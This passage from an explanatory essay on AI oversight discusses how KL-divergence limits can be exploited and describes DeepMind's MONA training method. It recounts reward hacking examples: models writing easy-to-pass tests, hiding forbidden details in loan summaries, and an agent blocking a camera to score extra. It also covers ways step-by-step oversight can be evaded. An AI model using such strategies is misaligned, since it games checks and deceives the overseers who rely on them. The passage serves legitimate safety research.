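The guarantee also depends on measuring departures from the trusted person herself, but in practice a system would use a model that predicts what she would do. In 2024 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell showed that a limit on KL divergence from such a model can fail even if the model predicts very well.

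A good predictor stays uncertain about situations it has never seen. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that, in a completely new situation, the person would do whatever maximizes the score. The model's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least a thousandth of the probability under that hypothesis. An optimizer can therefore maximize the score for a million steps with a total density ratio of at most 1,000, or about 10 bits. After the first few steps, the predictor assigns a high probability to continued maximizing, so each further step barely increases the ratio.

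In familiar situations, the person's past behaviour would already have ruled this hypothesis out. But an optimizer may be able to create an unfamiliar situation, and research regularly does. Cohen and his colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the problem matters in practice, though they thought the systems of the time were too weak to show it fully. They propose that the system instead ask a person for help when plausible predictions of her behaviour disagree. That would be safer, but a system working at the frontier of a field might have to ask very often.

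### Approval for each step

A system can also learn to take steps a person approves of, instead of steps that are likely under a base distribution. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one such training method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final result can reinforce all the steps that led to it. If a system earns a high score by disabling a check and then cheating, training makes both actions more likely. With MONA, training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer can plan ahead, but the system gets no credit for later effects that the overseer didn't foresee. The system therefore has no incentive to take a step whose only benefit is that it lets the system cheat later.

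Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests separately, and the programs worked better by an independent standard.
- **Loan applications.** A model summarised each application without certain personal details and then decided on the loan using only its summary. The reward was biased and depended partly on those details. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the missing information in its summaries, and with MONA it didn't.
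- **Moving boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for every box it pushed into a hole, although its designers wanted only one. A camera ended the task once it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

In all three settings, the harmful strategy needed an early step that prepared for a later one, and MONA removed the incentive for that preparation. But these were small tests in which the researchers knew the harmful strategy in advance. MONA doesn't prevent a system from cheating within a single step, or prevent harm from a series of steps that an overseer approves one at a time. An overseer who sees only one $9,000 deposit, for instance, has no reason to object, so she needs to look at the history as well.

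MONA is also likely to miss discoveries whose early steps look unpromising. An overseer who shared some commentators' first reaction to AlphaGo's move 37 would have discouraged the move, and might also have discouraged the odd-looking step in Maynard and Guth's proof. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover the value of such a step from the eventual result, but MONA can't unless the overseer already suspects it.

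The system could try to persuade the overseer by explaining its reasons or running a small experiment. This would help with valleys that she can understand, but it might also reward arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Developers could instead let the system take several steps before anyone judges the result. If it took five steps at a time, it could cross a valley of four bad steps followed by a good one, but it could also complete a five-step trick before the overseer could object.
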